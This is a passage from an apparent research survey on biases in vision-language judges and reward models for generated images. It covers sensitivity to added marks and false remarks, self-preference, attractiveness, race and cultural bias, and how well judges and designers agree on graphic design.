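| Judge | Subject | Change | Before | After | Rise in points | Rise in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
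| GPT-4.1 | People | Brightness | 1.65 | 1.72 | 0.07 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | Indoor scenes | Boxes | 1.14 | 2.05 | 0.91 | 80% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Animals | Text | 0.83 | 1.74 | 0.91 | 110% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | People | Text | 3.57 | 4.59 | 1.02 | 29% |

The percentages are misleading because many of the original scores were low. The largest rise in points in this table is the second smallest as a percentage.

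Changing the brightness raised scores by a median of about 3% across all judges and subjects. Even that is probably too high, because the team tried 16 brightness levels and reported the most effective one for each judge and subject. Random variation alone would almost always produce a rise in at least one of the 16. Random variation can't explain the largest effects of text and boxes, though. One kind of added text raised the average score from every judge in all five subject areas. Boxes had less consistent effects and sometimes lowered scores.

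Larger judges weren't reliably steadier than smaller ones. Average scores rose in 23 of the 34 combinations of subject and change for GPT-4o, and in 22 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Hwang and colleagues describe GPT-4o as more sensitive to boxes than GPT-4o-mini, but they base this on percentage increases. In points, GPT-4o-mini's scores rose more for pictures of people and animals. GPT-4.1, however, was more sensitive to boxes than GPT-4.1-mini on most subjects by either measure.

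Telling GPT-4.1-mini in the prompt to ignore superficial changes didn't help much. Its average score for the original images fell from 1.36 to 1.27, but a black border still raised scores by 10%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect of the border to 7% but increased the effect of boxes from −1% to 4%. When judges compared two images instead of scoring one, they still chose images more often after the images were altered.

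### An audit of image-editing judges

FRAME didn't check whether its changes were harmless, and its judges are now old. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, October 2026) addressed both problems in an audit of judges that used 1,196 edited images from five public benchmarks. A judge receives the source image, the editing instruction and the result, then gives grades from 1 to 10 for following the instruction, editing quality and preserving other details.

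The team tested 13 changes. Ten altered the edited image, and the other three swapped the order of two images or added a remark to the judge's prompt. The five judges were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-4o with VIEScore's instructions.

To check that the ten image changes left the requested edit intact, the team had three VLMs inspect 110 examples of each change. The team also tested these checkers with images it had only re-saved, which should pass, and images in which it had undone or blurred the edit, which should fail. Gemini 3.5 Flash caught about nine in ten fully undone edits. GPT-4o-mini caught almost none, so its approval adds little evidence that an edit still follows its instruction. Gemini 3.5 Flash was also one of the judges in the audit, which makes it less independent as a checker.

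People therefore also inspected 30 examples of each change. They had doubts about only one change, which placed a magnified copy of the edited area in a corner. They marked 11 of those 30 edits as at least slightly affected, compared with none of the 30 re-saved images. The team left this change out of its overall counts.

The table shows the average change in two of the grades, from the lowest to the highest of the five judges.

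| Change | Following the instruction | Preserving details |
|---|---|---|
| False remark that earlier reviewers liked the edit | +0.24 to +0.45 | +0.21 to +0.69 |
| Stronger colour | −0.09 to +0.10 | −0.08 to +0.03 |
| Brighter image | −0.11 to +0.08 | −0.32 to −0.09 |
| Small watermark | −0.29 to +0.02 | −0.36 to +0.19 |
| Black border | −0.26 to +0.05 | −1.06 to −0.40 |
| Added word | −0.67 to −0.17 | −0.92 to −0.21 |
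| Box around the edited area | −0.39 to +0.03 | −0.86 to −0.11 |
| Sticker away from the edited area | −1.04 to −0.63 | −1.71 to −0.45 |

Stronger colour, which some trained reward models favour, had almost no effect on these judges. The sticker had the largest effect, although it covered at most 4% of the picture.

Not all of these shifts are errors. The human checkers were told to ignore the added marks and consider only the requested edit, but a sticker is also an unrequested change, so a lower grade for preserving details may be fair. The grade for following the instruction is a clearer test. If the instruction was to remove a car, a sticker elsewhere in the image doesn't affect whether the edit removed it, yet all five judges lowered that grade too.

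The position of a mark seems to matter, but the audit can't separate position from the type of mark. The sticker away from the edit lowered grades more than the box around the edit did, but the box reduced agreement with people more consistently. On the two benchmarks with suitable human ratings, the box lowered the rank correlation between judges and people by an average of 0.09. Huang and colleagues didn't vary the size of the edits, so the audit doesn't show whether judges prefer large edits to small ones.

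Added text, boxes and borders mostly raised scores in FRAME but lowered them in the audit. Newer judges can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-4o was a judge in both studies. Boxes raised its scores sharply in FRAME but barely changed its grade for following the instruction in the audit. One likely reason is that an editing judge also sees the source image, so it can easily recognise an added mark as something nobody asked for. FRAME's images also started with low scores, which left more room for a rise. A bias measured on one task may therefore differ in size, or even direction, on another.

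### Effects on verdicts and rankings

An invented statement about which image most people prefer can change a VLM judge's choice. The team added such statements to some of the audit's pairwise tests. When the statement named the image that people had actually rejected, the judges' agreement with people fell by 19 to 29 percentage points.

Small shifts in score can also change a ranking. Huang and colleagues added a word to the outputs of one image-editing model at a time and left the other models' outputs unchanged. On a benchmark with 17 models, this moved that model by 1.5 to 3.6 places on average, depending on the judge, and changed which model came first under every judge. On a benchmark with eight models, the average move was less than one place and the top model never changed. The same problem could affect ordinary leaderboards if one company puts a visible mark on all its images and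 the others don't.

A VLM judge's verdict can depend on which other images it sees. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) asked five open-weight VLMs to choose the best image from a set, then added images that the judge had rated below both leading candidates. The rate at which the winner changed was 22 to 31 percentage points higher than random variation would explain. For two Qwen3-VL judges, averaging over different image orders didn't remove the effect. Asking about one pair at a time, in both orders, kept the winner stable.

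### A steady judge can still ignore the image

A judge could pass a test of whether its scores stay steady by giving every image the same score, as it could with MJ-Bench's bias test. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) also includes changes that should lower the score. It tests 26 models with nine kinds of change, but the models grade written answers to questions about images, so the results are only indirect evidence about judging generated images.

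For harmless changes, the benchmark measures how little the grade moves:

steadiness = average of 1 − |y − y′| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)

where y is the original grade from 1 to 10 and y′ is the new one. A fall from 8 to 7 gives 1 − 1/7, or 0.86. The average was 0.84 after minor changes to the picture and 0.87 after adding text to it. Some of that movement is ordinary noise.

The judges did much worse when a change should have lowered the score. After Lee and colleagues replaced the picture with a black rectangle, the average judge deducted only 29% of the points it could have. At that rate, an answer that had earned a 9 would still get about 6.7. Gemini 3 Pro deducted 91% and GPT-5.1 only 19%, so a model's general ability is a poor predictor of how much it penalizes a missing picture.

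In this study, instructing the judge to inspect the question, the picture and the answer separately before grading raised Qwen3-VL-8B's overall reliability score from 0.66 to 0.73 and GPT-5 mini's from 0.61 to 0.65. A specific procedure may work better than FRAME's general warning, though the two studies tested different tasks.

### Do judges favour images from their own company?

VLMs tend to favour their own writing. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven VLMs graded one another's conversations about images, and each favoured itself, by an average of 2.6 points out of 100. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found the same tendency for image captions. These results may not carry over to generated images, because the image generator is usually a different model from the VLM that judges it.

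A fair test has to allow for strict judges and good generators. With judges and generators from two companies, one can compute

(Gemini's score − GPT's score, for Google's images) − (Gemini's score − GPT's score, for OpenAI's images)

If Gemini gives higher scores across the board, both brackets rise equally and the difference stays at zero. If each judge favours its own company, the difference is positive.

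*MDMR-Bench* graded the same images with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4, so its scores can be used to check whether a judge favours its own company's generators. Gemini's scores were higher than GPT-5.4's by an average of 3.4 points for Google's two generators and 2.4 points for OpenAI's two. The 1.0-point difference is in the direction of favouritism but too small to mean much. The judges' scores differed by 4.1 points for ByteDance's Seedream 5.0, which neither company made. Gemini also wrote the checklists that both judges used, and comparing the judges can't reveal any advantage the questions gave Google's generators.

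Two smaller checks found no favouritism either. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) had three VLMs accept or reject driving photographs to which generators had added fog, rain, snow or darkness. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 65% of Google's rain images, while the average for all three judges was 87%. The paper suggests that this is self-criticism, but Gemini was probably just strict, because its acceptance rate for all altered images was also about 20 points below the average. In *IGenBench* (2026), judges from Google, OpenAI and Zhipu AI ranked ten infographic generators almost identically.

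The strongest evidence of favouritism comes from *EduIllustrate* (2026). Gemini 3 Pro scored its own illustrated explanations 9.2 points higher than GPT-5 did, and GPT-5 scored its own 20.6 points higher than Gemini did. These gaps add up to about 30 points, which a difference in strictness can't explain. GPT-5 ranked itself first, while Gemini ranked it last. However, the VLMs were scoring lessons they had produced themselves, with both text and pictures, rather than images from separate generators.

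The evidence for generated images is limited. These checks compare judges with one another, not with people, so they would miss any preference that all the judges share.

### What averaging can and cannot fix

Averaging a judge's scores reduces random noise but not a bias that all the scores share. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point and a sticker lowers every score by 0.5. Averaging nine scores cuts the standard deviation to about 0.33, but the sticker still lowers the average by 0.5.

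A judge's scores can be noisy enough to make repeated scoring worthwhile. When Huang and colleagues showed Gemini 3.5 Flash the same edit twice, its grade for how well the edit followed the instruction changed by about 1.4 points on average. Kimi K2.5's grade changed by only about 0.2, so repeated scoring would help it much less.

Averaging a judge's scores over several altered copies of an image can also reduce a bias, but only if the copies vary the feature that causes it. Averaging over copies at different brightness levels makes the score depend less on the original brightness, but it doesn't reduce the effect of a sticker in the image, because every copy still contains the sticker.

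Using several judges helps when their biases differ. Huang and colleagues put the five judges' scores on a common scale and took the median. Naming the generator had no effect on the median, because it had raised some judges' scores and lowered others'. The sticker still lowered the median by 0.45 standard deviations, and the false remark about reviewers still raised it by 0.16, because each had shifted all five judges' scores in the same direction.

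Judges also tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine language models on a text task, which makes the panel worth about 2.2 judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would almost never have coincided like that. A larger judge may not help either. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, a VLM four times as large as the first image judge was lenient in the same way.

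Keeping only the verdicts on which judges or repeated runs agree can fail as well. In *When the Judge Acts*, a reordering test picked out the better verdicts of a position-biased judge, but it mostly discarded good decisions from a larger judge with almost no position bias. Requiring the biased judge to agree with a weaker judge kept the biased judge's wrong choices. A filter that works for one judge therefore needs to be tested again against human ratings before a developer uses it with another.

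## Whose taste do the scores encode?

Comparing a judge with human ratings can't reveal a bias that the raters share. Reward models learn from the choices of fairly small groups of people and reproduce their tastes, including a preference for attractive faces and polished pictures. Some of these models give such pictures higher scores even when the prompt describes something else.

### Attractive faces win votes

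In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) tested whether people confuse the quality of a portrait with the looks of the person in it. Forty-seven participants each ranked 20 sets of four faces. The instructions described every face as AI-generated, but half were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Participants then rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

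Participants tended to rank a face higher when they found it more attractive. Generation errors couldn't explain this, because the main analysis compared only the real photographs in each set. The effect was weaker when participants were asked about fidelity rather than aesthetics, but it was still present. If attractiveness had no bearing on the rankings, chance would produce a result this strong about twice in 1,000 studies with the fidelity wording, and less than once in 1,000 with the aesthetic wording.

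The researchers then used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard where generated faces competed against real ones. In the first test, the generated faces had an average attractiveness of 67.9, and the real faces averaged 34.1. The generated faces finished about 124 Elo points ahead, which implies that people would choose them 67% of the time. In the reverse test, the real faces were more attractive, by 63.5 to 53.7, but led by only 12 points. The attractiveness gap was much smaller in this test, so the two tests aren't symmetrical.

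The simulation shows that attractiveness could distort a leaderboard, but not that it has distorted a real one. Mannering and colleagues chose the faces to differ in attractiveness, and a real leaderboard includes many prompts without faces. The study also had few participants and took its photographs from a single source. Because participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, ranking a face highly may have influenced its rating.

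### From votes to scores

The team tested whether reward models had learned the same bias by using an editing network to alter 100 CelebA-HQ portraits. The network changed one of 40 attributes at a time, such as hair colour or attractiveness. The reward models scored the 16,000 edited images, with the prompt "a photo of a face" for models that needed one.

| Judge | Correlation between attractiveness edit and score | Attribute with the strongest correlation |
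|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1, an update of HPSv2 | 0.68 | Attractiveness |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Attractiveness |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Attractiveness |
| MPS | 0.49 | Attractiveness |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |

Attractiveness wasn't among the five strongest attributes for plain CLIP, the starting point for PickScore, MPS and HPSv2.1. That suggests the bias comes from preference training. ImageReward's annotators rated fidelity separately before ranking the images, which may be why its correlation is the lowest. When a language model wrote a caption for each face, ImageReward's correlation disappeared, but the others remained.

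An edit meant to make a face more attractive may also make it look younger or smooth its skin. On two sets of unedited photographs, the correlation between HPSv3's scores and attractiveness labels was 0.35, so attractiveness accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores. On generated portraits with detailed prompts, the correlation ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 across four reward models. Attractiveness therefore seems to matter most when the pictures are otherwise similar.

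Optimising for the score can change a face greatly and move it away from what the prompt asked for. Mannering and colleagues used ReNO, which leaves the generator unchanged and repeatedly adjusts the random noise an image starts from to raise its score. They gave the generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and used HPSv2.1 as the judge. After 20 steps, the average score had risen from 0.284 to 0.348, and a separate network's estimate of attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, had risen from 0.15 to 0.87.

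In a longer run on 300 images, 61 faces changed from male to female and only 3 changed the other way. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger.

The team also tried to remove the bias from existing scores. If S is the original score and A is the estimated attractiveness, the corrected score is

S′ = S + β₀A + β₁

The method picks β₀ and β₁ to minimise

(S − S′)² + λ × I(A; S′)

where I is mutual information, which is zero if knowing a face's attractiveness doesn't help predict its score. The first term keeps the corrected scores close to the originals, and λ sets the balance. For images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correction reduced HPSv3's correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09.

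The correction takes little compute because it doesn't retrain the reward model. But the network that estimates attractiveness was trained on particular people's labels, so the corrected scores also reflect those people's taste. The team didn't test whether the corrected scores measure image quality better. They consider it more promising to change how the data is collected, such as by asking annotators to judge fidelity or to rate several qualities separately.

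### Race and gender

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored matched portraits that differed mainly in apparent race or gender. HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked white people highest on average and Asian people lowest. This ranking held even for negative prompts, such as ones containing "dishonest", so a simple association between white faces and praise can't explain it. VQAScore did show such an association, ranking white people highest for positive prompts and much lower for negative ones.

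Prompts that named an occupation produced the largest gender gaps. Images of men tended to score higher for jobs held mostly by men in the United States, and images of women for jobs held mostly by women. Men also scored higher for many mostly female jobs, but women didn't score higher for mostly male ones. The gaps were smaller when a uniform or background showed the person's job. A bare portrait has little besides the face to connect the person with the job, so stereotypes influence the score more.

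Some of the matched portraits also differed in earrings, facial hair or background, which could account for part of the gaps.

A modest gap in scores can greatly affect best-of-N selection. Suppose a generator makes eight equally good portraits, four each of people from two groups, and the judge's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. If the judge adds 0.5 to every score for one group, the winning image will show someone from that group about 69% of the time.

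Abdel Magid and colleagues also used ReNO to test how optimising an image for a reward model's score changes the people depicted. They first searched for starting noise that made the prompt "a photo of a doctor" produce, for example, an Asian woman, then optimised the image for the score. Afterwards, a classifier labelled 89% of the originally non-white people as white with HPSv2, 76% with ImageReward and 36% with CLIP.

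Any disturbance to that carefully chosen noise might have moved the image back towards the generator's usual depiction of a doctor. To check the direction of each score's effect, the team also ran the procedure in reverse, lowering the score, and apparent race changed less often. So the score itself explains at least part of the shift. The classifier is only a rough measure of race, because it compares each image's CLIP embedding with those of portraits of people who had reported their own race.

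Apparent gender didn't always shift in the same direction. Optimising for ImageReward turned more than 39% of the women depicted into men, whereas HPSv2.1 mostly did the opposite in Mannering and colleagues' test. The two studies also used different prompts, one for people at work and the other for faces.

Optimising for PickScore instead raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual, by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The votes themselves are one possible source of these biases. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) found gender and racial preferences in the human choices used to train HPSv2 and PickScore.

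### When the prompt asks for an ugly picture

Artists sometimes want blur, harsh light or clashing colours. In the position paper *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models favour images that follow such requests. They had a VLM add two to four qualities that people usually consider bad, such as poor lighting, to each of 300 ordinary captions. Generators made one image from each ordinary caption and one from its altered version. The reward models scored both images against the altered caption. A large VLM also chose which image fitted that caption better, and its choices closely matched people's.

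| Judge | Chose the image that fitted the altered prompt |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| GPT-5 | 85.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

The paper's other figures imply that the image made from the altered prompt was the right answer in nearly every pair. A judge that always picked the less polished image would therefore have scored close to 100%, so the test can't show that BLIP and CLIP are good judges. It does show that preference training made models less responsive to these requests, because every reward model in the table except HPSv3 started from BLIP or CLIP. The effect varied widely, and PickScore did about as well as GPT-5.

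HPSv3 also did badly on negative emotions. The team edited happy faces to look angry, afraid or sad, then used prompts that asked for the negative emotion. HPSv3 scored the correct face higher in only 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so in 96%, 79% and 95% of cases, so the edited expressions were recognisable.

Another test used 2,928 real photographs with deliberate blur, grain, extreme exposure or similar effects. For each one, a generator made a clean picture of the same subject. Even when the prompt described the photograph's unusual style, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15.

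The team's comparison of famous art with generated images is less convincing. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86 on HPSv3, lower than images from most recent generators. But the paintings and generated images had different prompts, and HPSv3's scores may not be comparable across prompts.

### Who rated the training images

The LAION aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, so it applies the same taste to every image. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited it in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, using 6.5 out of 10 as the threshold for a highly rated image. In a collection that LAION had filtered with the predictor, images whose captions mentioned women were more likely than chance to pass 6.5, while those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely to. Mannering and colleagues' edits fit this pattern, since earrings raised the predictor's score and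 a moustache lowered it.

The audit also covered 249,351 images from New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the museum's departments for Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the art of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania.

Taylor and colleagues describe this as an imperial gaze that judges art by white, Western tastes. But the type of object probably explains part of it. Only one of 37,709 works of European sculpture and decorative art passed, and Greek and Roman art had the lowest median score of any department. The predictor evidently scores flat, realistic pictures higher than photographs of objects.

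The predictor showed the same preference when scoring paintings, most of them Western, from the online encyclopedia WikiArt. Cityscapes, landscapes and portraits made up 39% of the collection but 73% of the images it passed. It passed 208 of 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès, who painted realistic street scenes, but only one of 762 by Picasso.

The ratings came from a narrow group of people. The photographs and their ratings came from an English-language contest site between 2002 and 2012. Fifty volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings for the generated images, and 18 volunteers rated the logos. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, chose the predictor's design and the balance of its training data according to his own taste.

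HPSv3's dataset is much larger and more recent, but Guo and colleagues note that 89% of its annotators were aged 18 to 40. They also object to its strict filters, which remove pairs on which people disagreed, because unconventional tastes would show up in those pairs.

### Raters in different countries

People in different countries may expect different things from the same prompt. For *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) collected 10,911 ratings of generated images in ten countries. Each image showed a scene from one country, and three people with that cultural background rated it. The raters considered what the prompt stated and what it implied, such as a sacred fire at a Hindu wedding.

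Of the judges, VIEScore with GPT-4o agreed best with people's overall ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.31. HPSv2 did relatively poorly, even though it was trained on human preferences. But human raters' scores correlated with each other at only 0.42, so even people from the same country often disagreed.

These raters also cared more about the prompt than most voters seem to. Their overall scores correlated at 0.68 with how well the image matched the prompt and at 0.45 with image quality, whereas people voting on images side by side often choose mainly by looks. The difference is likely partly because Nayak and colleagues' raters first had to assess the match and explain any faults. Measured preferences therefore depend on the rating procedure as well as the raters.

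Training on these ratings helps a judge predict them. In *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, Chang and Chen (2026) trained a small VLM on pairs from *CulturalFrames* and reported 83.5% accuracy, compared with 76.8% for VQAScore and 72.5% for GPT-4o. The other judges weren't trained on that benchmark, so some of the lead may come from familiarity with it.

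Raters from one country can also agree with each other but disagree with raters from another. Convenience-store food, for instance, has a poor reputation in the United States but a good one in China. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had five American and five mainland Chinese raters answer questions of opinion about 626 generated images of food, fashion and architecture. Agreement within each group, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese raters, but the two groups' average ratings had a correlation of −0.12.

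The team deliberately included many images that would divide the groups, so the result doesn't show how much Americans and Chinese people disagree about ordinary pictures. The questions were also mostly about what the images showed, rather than how well a generator had made them.

Six VLM judges scored images more like the Chinese raters than the American raters, with average errors of 1.03 and 1.37 points respectively on a five-point scale. Much of this difference came from generous scoring rather than culture. The VLMs rarely gave a 1 or 2, and the Chinese raters gave higher scores than the Americans on most of the disputed images. Telling the VLMs to answer as Americans reduced their lean toward the Chinese ratings but did not remove it. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately.

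### Average taste and individual taste

Reward models usually predict an average rating, which may not match any one person's taste. For *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026), Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images, with 15 people rating each image. They trained a predictor, PAMELA, that uses a person's background and some of their earlier ratings. The table shows how often each model's ordering of two images matched one person's ratings and how often it matched the average ratings. None of the people tested had contributed to PAMELA's training.

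| Model | One person's order | Average order |
|---|---|---|
| PAMELA | 66.3% | 68.0% |
| HPSv3 | 64.3% | 67.7% |
| ImageReward | 59.8% | 57.6% |
| LAION predictor | 51.1% | 51.6% |

PAMELA's lead over HPSv3 was larger for individuals than for the average, as expected from personalisation, but still only 2 points. Either these images revealed little about individual taste, or a few earlier ratings aren't enough to learn it.

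A simpler approach keeps the existing reward models and learns how much each user cares about each score:

personal score = λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + … + λₖrₖ

Here each r is the score from one reward model, and the weights λ come from that user's choices. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) tested this on 631 users of Pick-a-Pic and found that the combination predicted their choices better than any single score. But the combination can't capture a taste that none of the scores measures.

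### Predicting votes or measuring quality?

Whether a preference for attractive faces counts as an error depends on what the score is for. Guo and colleagues accept that reward models identify pictures most people find pleasing, as their makers promised. A prompt like "a portrait of a woman" specifies very little, and other people's votes are reasonable evidence of what the user might like. If voters enjoy attractive faces, a judge that ignored attractiveness would predict their votes less accurately. Correcting the score would replace the voters' taste with a researcher's decision about which tastes should count.

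That defence works for a measure of popularity, but developers also use these scores to measure image quality. Mannering and colleagues compare two portraits. Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, made an attractive face with misshapen irises and unnatural teeth, and GPT-Image-2 made an unattractive face with no obvious flaws. Four reward models, including PickScore and HPSv2.1, all scored the flawed portrait higher. This is only one chosen pair, but a developer who took those scores as a measure of technical quality would pick the wrong generator.

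High accuracy can also hide a group of users whom the judge always fails. Suppose 60% of people always prefer warm light and 40% always prefer cool light. A judge that always picks the warmer image is right 60% of the time, and no judge that ignores who is asking can do better. But it is wrong every time for the people who prefer cool light.

The case against relying on votes is strongest when the prompt is explicit. If someone asks for a blurred photograph, a sharp one fails to follow the instruction, however many people would vote for it. Guo and colleagues consider the objections that such effects are technical faults and that pleasing the majority is a practical default. They answer that most of the qualities they tested are matters of style, and that a default needn't override a direct request.

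Google's Nano Banana supports their answer, because it makes conventionally attractive pictures by default but followed the unusual prompts well. But the researchers wrote those prompts to create a conflict between taste and instructions, so their tests don't show how often ordinary users run into such a conflict.

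## Can graphic design be judged the same way?

Graphic design can be judged only partly in the same way, because a poster, banner or app screen has to communicate something as well as look good. A judge has to consider whether people can read the text, whether the most important element stands out, and whether the design suits the client's brief. Reward models trained mostly on other kinds of picture do badly at this, and professional designers often disagree about which of two designs is better.

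Small faults also matter more in graphic design than in most pictures. A headline a few pixels out of line with the text below it makes a layout look careless, while shifting a painted teapot by the same amount wouldn't bother anyone. One wrong digit in the date makes a concert poster useless. Designers have names for the qualities involved, such as typography (the choice, size and spacing of lettering), alignment, and hierarchy (how clearly the layout shows what to read first).

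### Early tests with damaged layouts

A design template lists the position and size of every element. Researchers can damage a layout by changing those numbers, which gives them a better and a worse version without asking anyone to vote.

Haraguchi, Mitani and colleagues (2024), in *Can GPTs Evaluate Graphic Design Based on Design Principles?*, made 600 altered copies of 100 templates by shifting text sideways or changing its size. Sixty people rated the designs from 1 to 10 for alignment, overlap and white space. GPT-4o rated them in the same way, and hand-written formulas calculated scores from the elements' coordinates. On all three principles, GPT-4o's ratings correlated better with people's ratings than the formulas' scores did.

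When choosing between an original and its altered copy, GPT-4o became less accurate as the alterations got smaller. The formulas' one advantage over GPT-4o was on the smallest changes to alignment and white space, since they use exact coordinates and so register even a tiny shift.

*Design-o-meter* (Goyal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) trained a scorer with about 410,000 parameters, compared with billions in a typical VLM. The scorer learned from templates and from copies of them that the team had damaged in 22 ways, for example by moving, resizing or piling up elements.

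| Test pairs | Design-o-meter | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Same kinds of damage as in training | 95.0% | 68.8% |
| Clashing colours, which were not in the training | 90.5% | 72.9% |
| A good design and a damaged version of a different one | 87.5% | 63.5% |

The small scorer was clearly better at this task, but the task is narrow. Goyal and colleagues used only templates in which no text overlapped an image, so an overlap was probably a strong clue that a design had been damaged. They also used no human ratings, so some of the "bad" copies may have looked as good as the originals.

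*Can Vision-Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?* (An, Sun and colleagues, 2026) added the missing human check. The researchers made random changes to professional designs, and annotators decided by majority vote whether each altered design had a given flaw. The flaws covered 12 aspects of design, including balance, contrast, legibility and hierarchy. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, at 72.5%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 71.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 63.7%, so extra reasoning brought no clear advantage.

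Accuracy varied widely between the 12 aspects behind these averages. A small Qwen VLM was right 94% of the time about legibility and 14% about the psychological effect of colours. It may have given nearly the same answer to every question, which would usually be right for aspects where most designs fit that answer.

Finding the flaw was much harder. An and colleagues asked the VLMs to draw a box around the flaw, then scored each box by dividing its overlap with the correct box by the total area the two covered. GPT-5 averaged 0.20, which is the score for two boxes of equal size when a third of each overlaps the other.

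### Choosing between finished posters

A judge can pass the test by learning to detect traces of the damage in the damaged copy. But two real designs for the same brief may both be tidy. If one has more elegant lettering and the other a clearer hierarchy, the judge has to weigh these qualities as a designer would.

*PosterReward* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on two sets of generated poster pairs. One set came from older generators whose posters varied widely in quality, and the other came from stronger generators whose posters were closer in quality. Four professional annotators reviewed every pair, and the team kept a pair only if at least three of them agreed.

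| Judge | Older generators | Stronger generators |
|---|---|---|
| PosterReward | 86.7% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.4% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 75.2% |
| HPSv3 | 72.9% | 41.2% |
| HPSv2 | 70.8% | 43.7% |
| PickScore | 66.7% | 44.1% |
| ImageReward | 60.7% | 49.3% |

When comparing the better posters, HPSv3 usually gave a higher score to the one that the annotators had rejected. Lai and colleagues attribute this to general reward models focusing on a picture's overall look more than its typography and layout. Only 9.9% of the images in HPSv3's dataset are designs.

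PosterReward was trained on 70,000 pairs of posters. Three VLMs, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the winner of each pair, which is probably part of the reason PosterReward's results resemble GPT-5's. Its training data also included posters from the generators in the harder test. Familiarity with those generators can't fully explain its performance, because it did just as well on posters from the older generators, which it hadn't trained on.

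Position bias affected the general VLMs here too. On the harder set, GPT-5 was right 90% of the time when the better poster came first and 76% when it came second. For the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 95% and 29%.

### How far professional designers agree

The poster test left out pairs that divided the annotators, whereas *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) kept the disagreements. Two separate groups of five professional designers compared flyers, logos, invitations and other designs from four generators: FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite.

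One group worked from briefs describing the design's style, and the other from briefs describing its contents and layout. Together they covered nine criteria, with 80 prompts for each. For every prompt, each designer compared all six pairs of the four generators' images, and the team turned the choices into a ranking.

The team measured agreement between two designers with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / number of pairs

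It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and 0 on average for random ones. Here are two imaginary panels, each with three designers who rank designs A, B and C from best to worst:

| Panel | Ana | Ben | Caro | Average τ | Majority verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak shared taste | A, B, C | A, C, B | B, A, C | 0.11 | A beats B, B beats C, A beats C |
| Cycle | A, B, C | B, C, A | C, A, B | −0.33 | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |

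On the panel with weak shared taste, Ana and Ben agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so their τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Ana and Caro also get 0.33, while Ben and Caro get −0.33, and the average is 0.11. Agreement is low, but the majority votes still produce a clear order. On the other panel, each designer is consistent, but the majority votes form a cycle, so no design is best.

The real designers' agreement was close to that of the panel with weak shared taste:

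| Brief | Criterion | Average τ | Prompts with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Overall preference | 0.16 | 15% |
| Style | Mood and tone | 0.15 | 13% |
| Style | Visual hierarchy | 0.13 | 9% |
| Style | Colour harmony | 0.10 | 14% |
| Style | Typographic craft | 0.12 | 8% |
| Contents | Overall preference | 0.16 | 15% |
| Contents | Colours as requested | 0.14 | 11% |
| Contents | Layout as requested | 0.18 | 15% |
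| Contents | Text as requested | 0.22 | 6% |

A τ of 0.10 means two designers agree on 55% of pairs, and a τ of 0.22 means 61%. They agreed most on whether the requested text was correct, which is largely a matter of fact, and least on colour harmony. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues calculated a τ of 0.14 for people's rankings of sushi, 0.22 for films, and 0.30 for images from the four best generators in HPSv2's test set. The designs may have been closer in quality than those images, which would lower agreement even if the designers' tastes were no more varied.

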